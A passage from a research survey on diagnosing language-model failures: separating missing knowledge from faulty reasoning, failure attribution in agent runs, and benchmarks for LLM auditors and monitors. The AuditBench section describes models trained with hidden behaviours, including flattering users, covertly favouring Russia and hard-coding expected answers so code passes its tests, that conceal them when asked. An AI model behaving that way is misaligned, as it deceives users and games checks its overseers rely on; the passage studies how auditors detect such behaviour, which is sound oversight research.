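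The procedure probably counts too many failures as missing knowledge. The second attempt might succeed by luck, and the study describes no control in which the model tries again without new information. A model that corrects step 1 and then fails at step 3 counts as lacking knowledge, although something else also went wrong. The added knowledge can also amount to a correction. In one example, a model used an annual interest rate of 6%, and the grader added a note that the calculation required the monthly rate. A model that already knew this but had been careless would now get the step right, and the procedure would record a gap in its knowledge.

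A grader can also label failures without a second attempt. Li and colleagues did this with 1,260 science questions that OpenAI's o3-mini or o4-mini had failed with a low thinking budget and solved with a high one. The grader, GPT-4.1, was given a wrong answer and a right answer to each question and classified the cause of the failure as insufficient reasoning, missing knowledge, both or unclear. It attributed 91% of the failures to reasoning, and people who labelled a sample attributed 90% to it.

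These figures are weak evidence about failures in general, because the researchers picked questions that the same model could solve by thinking for longer, so the necessary facts were almost certainly in its weights. But Calderon and colleagues found that longer thinking also helps models recall facts, so a failure that disappears with more thinking may still have been a recall failure. The grader and the people may also have disagreed about individual questions, even though their percentages were similar.

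### Testing the knowledge separately

Another approach leaves the main question unchanged and tests the necessary knowledge with separate questions. Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) did this for medical reasoning in *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*. Models read a short clinical text and a statement, then decided whether the text implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open (entailment, contradiction or neutral). Each question came with two true-or-false probes about the medical knowledge it required.

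In one case, a patient with severe kidney disease takes 1,000 mg of the diabetes drug metformin twice a day. The main statement is that the treatment should improve her blood sugar, lower her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The first probe is that the dose is unsafe because her kidney disease greatly increases the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and the second is that the dose is safe. A model that accepts the first probe and rejects the second has learned the relevant fact, or can at least recognise it.

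Six models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered with and without instructions to reason step by step. The table averages the published results over the models and both kinds of prompt.

| Type of question | Main question | Knowledge probes |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a treatment caused an outcome | 46% | 93% |
| Whether drug, dose and patient fit together | 5% | 96% |
| Whether the evidence supports a diagnosis | 24% | 93% |
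| Which risk is most serious | 9% | 86% |

Jullien and colleagues report overall accuracy of 25% on the main questions (the figures in their table average 21%) and 92% on the probes. They conclude that the models have the medical knowledge but cannot apply it. When asked the same question repeatedly, the models gave their most common answer 87% of the time, so most of the errors were not random.

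The gap is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less certain. There were only ten questions of each type, all from a few templates. The probes are also easier, because guessing gives 50% on a true-or-false question and the metformin probe states the danger that a model has to notice unaided in the main question.

The answer key may also be faulty. Guessing among three options would give 33%, so an accuracy of 5% suggests that the models and the key systematically disagree. In one question, 8 of 20 wounds had healed after two weeks of treatment with a cream, and there was no untreated group for comparison. The statement to be judged is that the cream speeds up healing. The template for such questions gives "contradiction" as the right answer, but the paper's discussion praises a model for answering "neutral". "Neutral" also fits the paper's definitions better,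 since the text does not rule out that the cream worked. If the scoring followed the template, it marked careful answers like this one as wrong.

A fuller test would add the true probe to the main question. If the models still failed, not knowing that fact could no longer explain the failure, and the company could check whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the answer key.

### Invented worlds

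When a model answers a question about real documents correctly, it is hard to tell how much of the answer comes from the text and how much from the model's memory. Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *SynthWorlds* by building two versions of the same world. They took a network of facts from Wikidata, a public database, and renamed the people, places and organisations in it. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent, Toronto became Metrovale, and the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. A language model wrote documents about the invented world, and a program then put the real names back to produce a matching set about the real world.

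The real and invented worlds each have 6,290 documents, with the same sentences and links. General knowledge, such as that hospitals have doctors, is equally useful in both. Only memories of particular people, places and organisations stop being useful in the invented world. The difference in a model's performance between the two worlds therefore measures how much it gains from such memories. Gu and colleagues call this difference the knowledge advantage gap.

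One task has 1,200 questions that require facts from several documents. For example, a question might ask whom Ryan Reynolds's birthplace was named after. A model has to find that he was born in Vancouver and that the city was named after George Vancouver. In the invented world, the actor, the city and its namesake have different names, but the steps are the same.

Gu and colleagues scored the answers from 0 to 100 by how closely their words matched the answer key. Without documents, the models scored around 20 in the real world and almost zero in the invented one, which confirms that memory didn't help there. When a search system fetched documents once before the model answered, scores rose in both worlds, but the gap between the two worlds widened by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the model could alternate between searching and reasoning, the gap was 5.2 points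 smaller than without documents for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 smaller for Gemini, but gaps of roughly 15 and 10 points remained.

When Gu and colleagues supplied all the necessary documents, mixed with irrelevant ones to make ten in total, the models did as well in the invented world as in the real one, or slightly better. This is strong evidence that the gap in the search conditions came mainly from difficulty finding the right documents. The search system relied on a language model, and it found fewer of the right documents when the names were unfamiliar. An auditor who looked only at the results from the search conditions might have concluded that the models reasoned badly about unfamiliar material.

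In the other task, a model had to click links to get from one page to another, for example from Geoffrey Hinton to Ryan Reynolds. When it could see only the links on each page, the gap in success rates was about 30 points for GPT-5-mini and 20 for Gemini. Letting it read the pages reduced the gap by only 9.3 and 7.0 points. In the real world, a model could use what it remembered about pages it had not yet visited. For example, it could remember that Ghent is in Belgium, so Ghent's page may link to Brussels. The pages it had already read could not fully replace this knowledge, so the task had no true full-information condition.

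The company could apply this method to its old incident records by renaming the people, files and servers and testing the auditor model on both versions. If the model did worse on the renamed records, it was probably relying on familiar names or on memory of the incidents themselves. Gu and colleagues tested only one pair of worlds and two kinds of task, so the gap they found may differ in size from any gap in the company's tests.

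### When the material gives away the answer

Critics can argue that the full-information comparison proves too little, because the supplied documents may state the answer. For example, a model could copy "the deletion came before the approval" from a report without comparing any times.

How much it matters that a supplied document states the answer depends on the question. If the question asks for a single fact, such as what `unlink` does, the manual page is supposed to contain the answer, and a correct reply still shows that the model lacked information. If the question is meant to require an inference, a document that states the conclusion lets the model answer without making that inference. The company would then record a reasoning failure as missing information. For the deleted-file question, it should supply the log and the register but leave out any later report on the incident.

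Li and colleagues checked for this problem by reading the facts taken from 300 of the reasoning records. They found none that revealed part of an answer or referred to details of the question. They also gave models the facts from their own reasoning, and scores did not change noticeably. Qwen's score on GPQA, for example, went from 35.3% to 34.2%. This second check is less reassuring, because facts from DeepSeek-R1, which solves many more of the questions, could point towards the solution even if facts from a weak model's reasoning do not.

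Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing each step of a question from a different document and leaving the intermediate answers out of the question, so no single passage contains the whole chain.

### When more text makes answers worse

Added text can also mislead a model. *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question about who plays Jason in the television series *General Hospital*. Llama 2 13B answered correctly from memory, but incorrectly when a search returned a passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor who had played a different character.

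Across five sets of questions, giving the model a random passage lowered its accuracy by more than 10 points on average. Even the top Google result lowered accuracy on two of the sets, one of which includes questions such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could lift a rhinoceros. For a question like that, the search may find text about the actor or the animal, but the model has to work out the comparison itself.

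The researchers then examined 240 questions that the model had answered correctly without a passage but incorrectly with a poor one. The passage had caused the error in 73% of them. The company should therefore read the 6 answers that seemed to go wrong because of its manual before concluding that the manual caused all 6 errors.

Yoran and colleagues also showed that training could partly fix this weakness in Llama 2. After they fine-tuned the model on about 1,000 examples that mixed useful and useless passages, it did about as well with random passages as a similar model that was trained and tested without any passages. Llama 2 is old, and a newer auditor model may ignore irrelevant text much better. The company can easily check this by adding an unrelated manual page to questions that the model already answers correctly.

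Length is a related difficulty, because a model that can use a line from the register may still overlook it among thousands of others. Li and colleagues left out two science benchmarks with very long inputs because the length would have made it harder to separate knowledge from reasoning. Dou and colleagues controlled for length in their formula experiment by adding an equal amount of irrelevant text to the conditions without the key knowledge. But the irrelevant text may itself cause errors, which would lower the baseline and exaggerate the benefit of the knowledge.

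The company can separate these effects by asking each question in four ways: alone, with unrelated text as long as the manual, with the whole manual, and with only the few lines that matter. A drop in accuracy from the first to the second shows how much extra text hurts. If the model succeeds with the few lines but fails with the whole manual, it can use the fact but has trouble finding it. A better search tool might fix that without any change to the model. The same method works for testing an auditor model that reads an agent's log.

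### When the test software creates the result

Even a well-designed comparison can fail because of a programming mistake. *Auditing the Audit* documents a series of such mistakes that its authors made while testing five safety benchmarks on two small models. They edited questions and checked whether the scores changed when they should.

One kind of edit changed the labels on the answer options. The program saved the new labels where the scoring code never read them, so on two benchmarks every edited prompt was identical to the original. An earlier check missed this because it covered a different part of the software, where at most 1.8% of the edits had no effect. The company could make the same mistake with its approvals register. If the program never put the register into the prompt, the model would do equally badly in both conditions, and the company would wrongly conclude that missing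 information was not the problem.

Another fault was in the program that extracted the model's answer from its text. On one benchmark it could read only 44% of Qwen's answers, and it counted the rest as wrong. This is especially risky when the two conditions lead to different styles of answer, for example if a model given a manual quotes it before answering.

One software fault made a model appear to score 99% on a test of social bias, because the software treated the stereotyped sentence as the right choice every time. On another test, the researchers introduced a new fault while repairing an old one. The scoring program looked for two particular words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common answer. As a result, rewording the questions seemed to have no effect at all. The researchers noticed the fault only because they inspected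 the underlying probabilities.

Li, Fan and Zhuang recommend checking the exact text that the scorer uses, requiring the program to read at least 95% of the answers, and writing, for every repair, a test that would fail if the old fault returned. They also recommend that auditors publish the faults they found, with the scores before and after each repair. Their evidence comes from a single project, so it shows that these faults happen but not how often.

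The company can also put a made-up code, such as "Q7-amber-19", into the register and ask the model to repeat it. The model cannot know the code from training, so a correct reply shows that the register reached the prompt. If the model says there is no such code, the company should inspect the saved prompt before drawing any conclusion about the model's capability.

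## Inferring the cause from transcripts and internal activity

The company can't always supply the missing material and ask again. The developer may have withdrawn the model, or the websites that an agent read may have changed. The company then has to infer the cause from what it saved, usually the prompt, the model's written reasoning and its answer. If it also has the model's weights, it can examine the model's internal activity.

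### Labelling errors by type

The usual method is to list error types and have people or a grader model choose one for each failed answer. *Diagnosing Failures in Large Language Models' Answers* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to 21,702 answers from two chatbots, mostly in Chinese. About 8,000 of the answers contained an error. The list has six main categories (instruction following, response quality, knowledge, reasoning, safety and other) and 15 subcategories. Three annotators labelled each answer independently, and a senior expert reviewed the labels and settled disagreements.

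Labellers can agree by chance, especially when one label is very common, so researchers report a corrected measure called kappa:

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e),

where *P*o is the observed rate of agreement and *P*e the rate that chance would produce. If two people agree on 90% of cases and would agree on 60% by chance, kappa is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Xu and colleagues' annotators reached 0.83 for error types, which is very high. A small model that the researchers trained on the labels scored 0.829 out of 1 on micro-F1, a measure of how well its labels matched the human ones.

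High agreement shows that people apply the list consistently, but the list may not separate causes. The "incorrect answers" subcategory under knowledge covers any wrong answer to an objective question. The auditor model's "no" in the deleted-file case fits this description even if the model had both documents and put the times in the wrong order. The annotators also chose only the most relevant label, so they could not record that a model both lacked a fact and reasoned badly.

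*SEABED* (Rajgarhia, Shaik and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 as a grader to label errors on a test of speech understanding in Indonesian, Thai and Malay. The grader examined 1,629 responses from three models to the same 10% sample of the questions, comparing each model's stated reasoning with a reference transcript of the recording. It labeled 56.9% of the wrong answers "comprehension" errors, meaning that the model recognized roughly the right words but misinterpreted them. Another 25.2% were "perception" errors, in which the model got the words wrong. Only 3.8% were "reasoning" errors, and the rest involved invented content, refusals or unusable output. The researchers manually checked only a small random subset of the labels.

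Another experiment in the study can be used to test one of the labels. On questions about speech in Thai regional dialects, perception errors made up 62.2% of the errors of Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and 54.9% of those of MERaLiON, a model built for the region. If mishearing was the main problem, replacing the recording with a transcript should have helped. The transcript raised the accuracy of the slightly older Gemini 3.5 Flash from 59% to 82%, but lowered MERaLiON's from 35.5% to 10.8%. The result for Gemini supports the label. MERaLiON may have misheard less often than the labels suggest, or it may handle written dialect even worse than spoken dialect. A label such as "perception error" or "knowledge error" is therefore a hypothesis until supplying the missing word or fact changes the answer.

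### When every label describes bad reasoning

The available labels also limit what a study can find. In *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026) tested how well six open models trace a fault in a cloud computing system to its source. They ran 48,000 simulated scenarios built from 300 faults. The best model's first three guesses included the right component and type of fault in 36% of cases on the easier of two systems and 9% on the harder one.

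The researchers developed a list of 16 failure types by reading 170 outputs over several rounds and revising the definitions each time. One type is "temporal misordering", which resembles the auditor model's mistake with the approval. Another is "anchoring bias", in which a model settles on one explanation too early. OpenAI's GPT-5 then applied the list to 3,073 of the runs. Two researchers checked 30 of these and reported a kappa of 0.92.

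All 16 types describe errors in reasoning or tool use, so the list has no label for a run in which the necessary data were missing. A model that guessed because it had too little data might receive the label "evidential insufficiency", which means that it relied on weak evidence. Riddell and colleagues tested the effect of missing data separately, by withholding one kind at a time. Without performance measurements, accuracy at locating the fault usually fell by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without logs, accuracy at naming the type of fault fell by up to 13 points. Removing the records of calls between services often improved the results, apparently because those records distracted the models.

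The labels helped to predict failure. A correct diagnosis was at least 45% less likely when GPT-5 found anchoring bias, stalled reasoning, an arbitrary choice of evidence or a failure to update beliefs. But a difficult fault could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong diagnosis. Two other labels, including "evidential insufficiency", were associated with more correct diagnoses. Riddell and colleagues attribute this to their scoring. Each model had to offer three explanations, so a run could receive an error label for one explanation and still count as correct because of another.

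### Whether the written reasoning caused the answer

Graders rely heavily on the model's written reasoning, which may not show how the model reached its answer. If the auditor model writes that staff approved the deletion at 14:05, it may have misread the register, or it may have settled on "no" for another reason and invented a time to match. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which models gave plausible but inaccurate explanations of how they had reached their answers.

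In the SEABED audit, the stated reasoning for 15.1% of correct answers either cited no evidence from the recording or pointed to a different answer. For MERaLiON, the figure was 26.1%. Rajgarhia and colleagues acknowledge that even when the reasoning cites the right sounds, the audit does not prove that those sounds led the model to its answer.

### How often attribution is right

To measure how well any of this works, researchers need failures with known causes. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents work together. Their data set, Who&When, records which agent caused each failure and at which step. (CatchBench reuses some of these runs.)

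They define the cause of a failed run as the earliest decisive mistake. An agent's mistake is decisive if the run would have succeeded with that action corrected and the later actions adjusted to match. Three experts identified these mistakes by reading the logs, which took them about 84 hours in total. When an agent had searched the web, they had to visit the sites to see whether the information was unavailable or the agent had failed to find it. The experts were unsure of about 15 to 30% of their labels and settled those by discussion, so the labels treated as truth in this data set are partly a matter of judgement.

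OpenAI's GPT-4o searched for the causes in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, and repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log worked best for naming the agent responsible (53.5% correct on average), while going step by step worked best for finding the exact step (14.2% correct).

*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for much newer models on part of the same data. The table compares these results with GPT-4o's best result on each measure when it was not given the correct answer to the original task. The short runs come from automatically generated systems and the long ones from a system designed by hand.

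| Model | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 29.1% | 19.1% | 12.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o (2025) | 51.1% | 16.6% | 53.4% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The newer models find the failing step far more often, but still miss it about half the time in short runs and more than 60% of the time in long ones. The comparison with 2025 is rough because the test sets differ. The new percentages appear to come from only 63 short and 28 long runs, so the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.8's 39.3% success rate on long runs would be about 24% to 58%.

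Who&When Pro, a successor data set, does not rely on experts' opinions about the cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes how its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gave them 12,326 failures with a known cause, although inserted errors may differ from those that agents make on their own. *DeFA* (2026) reports that some of the runs still have more than one acceptable answer. The data also include notes that reveal where the errors are, and *BLADE* (2026) removed these notes before its tests.

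Finding the right step doesn't always reveal the cause. Suppose a method correctly picks the step where an agent reported that the register contained no approval. The entry may have been missing, or the agent may have searched under the wrong date. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore also scores the reasons that models give for a failure, using GPT-5.1 to compare them with human explanations. Two other grader models ranked the tested models in much the same order, though all three graders could make the same mistakes.

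Attribution is more useful for groups of failures than for single ones. On the long runs in Who&When, all three methods using GPT-4o correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. A company can also correct its totals if it has confirmed the causes of some failures by experiment. Suppose its grader labels 80% of real knowledge failures "knowledge", along with 30% of the others. If *k* is the true share of knowledge failures, the share labeled "knowledge" will be 0.8*k* + 0.3(1 − *k*). If that share is 50%, the true share is 40%. This correction works only if the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the new failures.

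### Looking inside the model

Zheng and colleagues also tested whether models that fail to name the faulty step can still detect it. For seven small open models, they trained probes, the simple classifiers that Gekhman and colleagues used to look for hidden knowledge. Each probe scored every step of a run from the model's internal activity at the end of that step. For all seven models and both kinds of run, the highest-scoring step was the faulty one more often than the step the model named. For Qwen 7B on the short runs, the probe found 47.6% of the faulty steps, while the model found 14.3% with the best prompt.

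Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have more information than their answers show. But the probes were trained on labelled examples, so they may have learned where in a run mistakes usually occur. A probe trained only on the position of each step would show how much this affects the results.

Their other experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the models' behaviour. It used attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. The researchers found heads that tended to focus on the failing step, then used the step these heads focused on to adjust the heads that most influenced the answer. All seven models then identified the right step more often than with any of the prompts. Qwen 7B's accuracy rose to 30.2% on the short runs. However, the researchers had used labelled runs to select the heads that focus on mistakes, so the method still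 depended on outside information.

Neither experiment distinguishes missing knowledge from poor reasoning. Wang and colleagues looked for internal differences between the two by comparing 24 benchmarks that mainly require one or the other. They count a task as knowledge retrieval if the model has to recall information with little change, and as reasoning if it has to combine or transform information. They measured three things:

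- **Attention entropy** measures how widely a model spreads its attention over the input. If *p*j is the share of attention on token *j*, the entropy is −Σ *p*j log *p*j, which is low when a few tokens receive most of the attention.
- **Activation sparsity** is the share of values in the model's internal state that are close to zero.
- **Probe accuracy** shows how often a probe can predict the correct option before the model answers.

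The sparsity measurements partly reflected how the questions ended. The benchmarks at first seemed clearly ordered by sparsity, but adding the word "Answer:" to the end of every question changed the order considerably. Knowledge and reasoning benchmarks did not differ significantly in sparsity, with or without the added word.

The probes gave a clearer result. For Qwen2.5 7B, a probe beat always choosing the most common answer by 69 points on a set of science questions, but by only 11 points on a set of mathematics questions. The difference between knowledge and reasoning tasks remained when the researchers swapped the prompts. In a separate analysis, attention entropy varied more while the model was writing wrong answers than right ones on both kinds of task, so it may help flag errors but does not indicate their cause.

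Wang and colleagues do not claim a strict separation between knowledge and reasoning inside models. Most tasks need both, and differences in the wording of the answer options could explain some of the results. They also did not test whether altering the models' internal activity changed the answers, so they report associations, not causes. They compared whole benchmarks, so an auditor could not use their results to decide why a model got the deleted-file question wrong.

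### Checking patterns across many failures

An auditor who has many failures to examine can also look for what they have in common. For example, if the auditor model fails most often when the register is long, it may have trouble finding the right entry. But an auditor who tries dozens of explanations will probably find one that fits by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose a procedure called Janus to guard against this.

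1. The auditor lists yes-or-no properties of the questions, such as whether the input is long. The list must be final before anyone looks at the errors that the audit will analyse.
2. The auditor divides the questions into a discovery set and a held-out set.
3. On the discovery set, a program calculates the "lift" of each property, which is the error rate on questions with the property minus the rate on those without it.
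4. The program then creates decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the questions. A decoy has no real connection to the errors, so its lift shows how large a difference chance can produce.
5. The program picks the lowest threshold at which chance should account for at most 10% of the properties that pass. With *L* properties and *K* decoys, of which *R* and *D* have a lift at least as large as the threshold in either direction, the estimated share is (*L* / *K*) × *D* / *R*.
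6. The auditor reports a property only if its lift on the held-out set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

For example, suppose 6 of 10 properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. Chance alone should produce about 8 × 10/200 = 0.4 passes among the properties, or about 7% of the 6 that passed, so the threshold is acceptable.

Repantis and colleagues tried this on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to find a code in a set of linked tables. The model always had the facts it needed. It failed 65% of the questions that required a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. Janus confirmed this pattern and five more, four of which also involved long chains. In one failure, the model gave the result of the first of three lookups as its final answer. This suggests it stopped early, though the researchers note that the answer does not reveal its internal reasoning.

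Janus confirmed no pattern in the errors on samples from two public benchmarks. This is only weak evidence that there was no pattern, because the samples were small. In simulations of the three audits, Janus detected a real difference less than 10% of the time when the difference was 5 to 15 points. The difference had to be about 36 points or more for Janus to detect it in 80% of simulations.

The decoys and the held-out set exclude many, but not all, explanations that fit only by chance. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, Janus still reported at least one pattern in 2.6 to 8.5% of trials, depending on the audit. A standard statistical correction for testing many explanations, followed by the same held-out check, reported one in about 1.5% of trials. The correction also confirmed the same six patterns as Janus in the tables experiment, so the decoys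 offered no clear advantage.

Janus cannot identify an explanation that isn't on the list, or show which of two properties causes the errors when they occur together. If the company's longest registers also have the most missing entries, length will pass every check as an explanation even if the missing entries cause all the errors. The company could test the effect of length alone by comparing long and short registers that are known to be complete.

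## When the auditor is itself a language model

The company's auditor model reads many logs and will sometimes miss a deletion that nobody approved. A low audit score could come from an incomplete record or a weak method, and most tests cannot show which because they fix how much of a run the auditor can see. CatchBench, a benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, varies how much evidence the auditor sees.

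### Before, during and after a run

CatchBench distinguishes three situations by what exists for the auditor to read.

- **Before the run**, there is only the agent's task and the list of tools and permissions it will have. The auditor has to say which permissions the task does not need. The data are 1,187 agent configurations from six sources.
- **During the run**, the auditor sees the steps so far and has to predict whether the run will fail.
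- **After the run**, the auditor has the complete record. It has to say whether the run failed, which step caused the failure or what kind of fault it was.

For the last two, the benchmark uses 1,162 recorded runs: 126 failed runs from Who&When, 376 attempts to repair software from SWE-Gym, and 660 customer-service conversations from tau-bench. Zhao and colleagues scored 72 entrants, including simple rules that look for risky permissions, statistical detectors, and 11 language models.

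Comparing scores across the three situations does not isolate the effect of the extra evidence, because the metrics, labels and entrants also differ. The best entrant at finding unneeded permissions before a run scored 0.695, and the best at naming the faulty step after a run scored 0.452. The first number is an F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the unneeded permissions and raises few false alarms. The second is the share of runs in which the method named the right step. Flagging every permission would score 0.601 on the first test, and picking a step at random scored 0.119 on the second.

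Only one part of CatchBench changes the evidence and nothing else. Zhao and colleagues cut each run at 25%, 50% and 75% of its length and had the same methods predict failure from each piece and from the whole run. They scored the predictions by the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows three of the methods.

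| Data | Method | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | Trained on all features | 0.813 | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.819 |
| SWE-Gym | Trained on size and event counts | 0.629 | 0.663 | 0.673 | 0.663 |
| SWE-Gym | One measure of links between steps | 0.364 | 0.534 | 0.589 | 0.648 |
| tau-bench | Trained on all features | 0.642 | 0.628 | 0.644 | 0.665 |
| tau-bench | Trained on size and event counts | 0.632 | 0.618 | 0.620 | 0.619 |
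| tau-bench | One measure of links between steps | 0.503 | 0.530 | 0.565 | 0.568 |

On SWE-Gym, the method with all the features did almost as well with a quarter of the run as with the whole run, so cutting the run short barely limited it. The method in the third row improved a great deal as it received more of the run, so the benefit of a longer run depends on the method. On tau-bench, no method reached 0.70 even with the complete run, so cutting runs short was not the main obstacle there. The sweep cannot show whether a better method would find more in the same runs.

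The early results on SWE-Gym look better than they are. Failed runs in that collection tend to be shorter than successful ones, and a run's final length can be calculated from the length of its first 25%, but nobody knows the final length while a run is still going. A flexible model that used only the size of the run scored about 0.79 at the 25% mark, and adding information about how the steps depended on one another made no clear difference.

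The sweep includes no language models. The 11 language models instead read the finished Who&When runs and tried to name the step that caused each failure. GPT-5.5 did best, getting 45% right, while the best method without a language model got 21%. Zhao and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, which scored between 45% and 50%.

Even these models did not receive complete records. To save space, the software cut the text of every step at 1,500 characters, which shortened 268 of the 1,099 steps and affected 108 of the 126 runs. A model that named the wrong step may have missed the fault because the software had removed the relevant text. Zhao and colleagues also tried two other ways of asking, but with tighter limits of 1,200 and 900 characters, so the comparison changed both the method and the evidence. Someone could separate the two by giving the same models the full text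 of the same runs.

### A perfect score from the order of a list

On one source in CatchBench, an auditor can score well because of the order in which tools are listed, rather than because of the evidence or its method. Each of the source's 340 configurations lists the tool the user needs first, followed by tools an attacker would want. A rule that keeps the first tool and flags the rest, without reading any names or permissions, finds all 510 excess permissions and raises no false alarms. The same rule scores only 0.446 and 0.106 on two of the other sources.

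Llama 3.3 70B, the language model that Zhao and colleagues tested on permissions, scored 0.990 on this source. It may not have relied on the order, since it scored 0.972 on another source with shuffled lists. But the researchers wrote that source themselves, and simple keyword rules also did well on it. Llama scored between 0.36 and 0.74 on the three sources taken from real projects and labelled by language models. Those scores are probably a better guide to how it would do on a company's own agents.

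Those three sources have a different weakness. Two language models supplied the labels, and a permission counted as excess only if both models labelled it as excess. Either model would therefore find every excess permission if tested as an auditor, because the answer key contains only permissions it had already flagged. The two models scored 0.824 and 0.955 on these sources, compared with 0.703 for Llama, which had no part in the labelling. The company should test its auditor model on labels that the model did not help produce.

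Llama's overall score also understated its ability at first because of a fault in the grading program. The program rejected five of its replies, mostly over small differences in the spelling of a permission's name, and recorded that the model had flagged nothing. One of the five concerned a server with 622 permissions, of which 337 were excess. When Zhao and colleagues excluded those five configurations, the score rose from 0.659 to 0.695.

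### Evidence that was available but unused

An auditor model often has tools to gather evidence itself. The quality of the record then depends on how well the model uses them, and evidence may be missing because the model didn't collect it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, others grow defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. None readily discloses its behaviour when asked. An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 has to identify each model's behaviour.

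1. The agent talks to the target model and uses any extra tool it has, until it has written 25,000 tokens. The tools' output does not count towards this limit.
2. It then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.
3. A grader model checks whether any of the ten guesses is right.

Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each target model with each of 13 sets of tools, which makes 896 runs per set.

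| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and one of three plain sampling tools, including text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Chat and summaries of earlier test conversations | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target model continues raw text instead of replying in a conversation, and it may reveal things that it would not reveal in a chat. The plain version of the tool did not help the agent. In the more successful version, a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied openings, the software has the target continue all of them, and the agent receives the results together. Both versions give the same kind of access to the target, so the agent could have obtained much of the evidence with the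 plain tool.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this difference the tool-to-agent gap and offer three explanations. One is that agents underuse the tools or use them badly. Agents never called the plain text-completion tool in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. On behaviours that the version of the tool with generated prompts reliably brought out, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs.

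Another explanation is that a tool can distract the agent. The summaries in the table come from Petri, an automated program that puts target models through prepared scenarios. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them. They spotted the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, down from 60. The honesty tool did more harm, because it often made target models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents followed these false leads.

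The remaining explanation is that an agent can have good evidence and fail to see what it means. One target model writes programs that pass their tests by hard-coding the expected answers. A tool for reading its internal activity reported a feature labelled "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which points towards the behaviour. The agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for faked test results. In another case, the summaries described a model growing more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

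These explanations correspond to different causes of failure. An agent that never calls the tool lacks the evidence. An agent that chases false admissions has poor evidence. An agent that misreads the growing enthusiasm has the information but draws the wrong conclusion, which is a failure of capability.

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, to see whether they produced useful evidence. In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 received a tool's output in a single prompt and made its ten guesses from that alone. In the other, a grader model, given the hidden behaviour, judged whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. If the grader finds strong evidence and the agent still fails, the agent either never obtained such evidence or did not interpret it correctly. The grader test may overrate the tools, since a clue is easier to recognise once you know the answer.

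The rise from about 35% to 58% measures more than under-use. The better tool also supplied up to 100 samples in one call, written by a model used only to vary them, so the agent had more evidence and less work. A fairer control would be an agent with the plain tool, instructed to call it 100 times.

The gain also depended heavily on the target model. With the better tool, success rates were 83 to 87% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points, and nobody has shown that the evidence was available to the investigator in those cases. The main results come from one underlying model, Llama 3.3 70B, and a small investigator. A stronger investigator might close part of the gap without help.

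### Stopping too early

Investigators can also fail by stopping before they have what they need. *From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined this in agents that take actions such as issuing refunds. Its benchmark, SafeActBench, has 656 cases from areas including customer service, finance and healthcare.

Suppose a customer asks an agent to refund a duplicate charge. Before paying, the agent should find the charge, confirm that it is a duplicate and check that it qualifies for a refund. An agent that skips these checks may still refund the right charge by luck. Lin and colleagues count that as a failure, because the agent had not established the facts when it acted. Their software records what each tool call revealed and which item it concerned. Reading that charge C1 was for $49.99 does not establish the amount of charge C2, even if the two amounts are the same.

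The same standard applies when the right decision is to do nothing. An agent passes such a case only if it completes the necessary checks and then leaves everything unchanged. Lin and colleagues call this "investigated non-action", and it resembles what an auditor does when it clears someone of suspicion.

The table gives results for five models, each with its family's scaffold. In the first kind of case, the model only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the others, it has to investigate with tools.

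| Model | Judgement only | Investigate, then do nothing | Investigate, then take one action |
|---|---|---|---|
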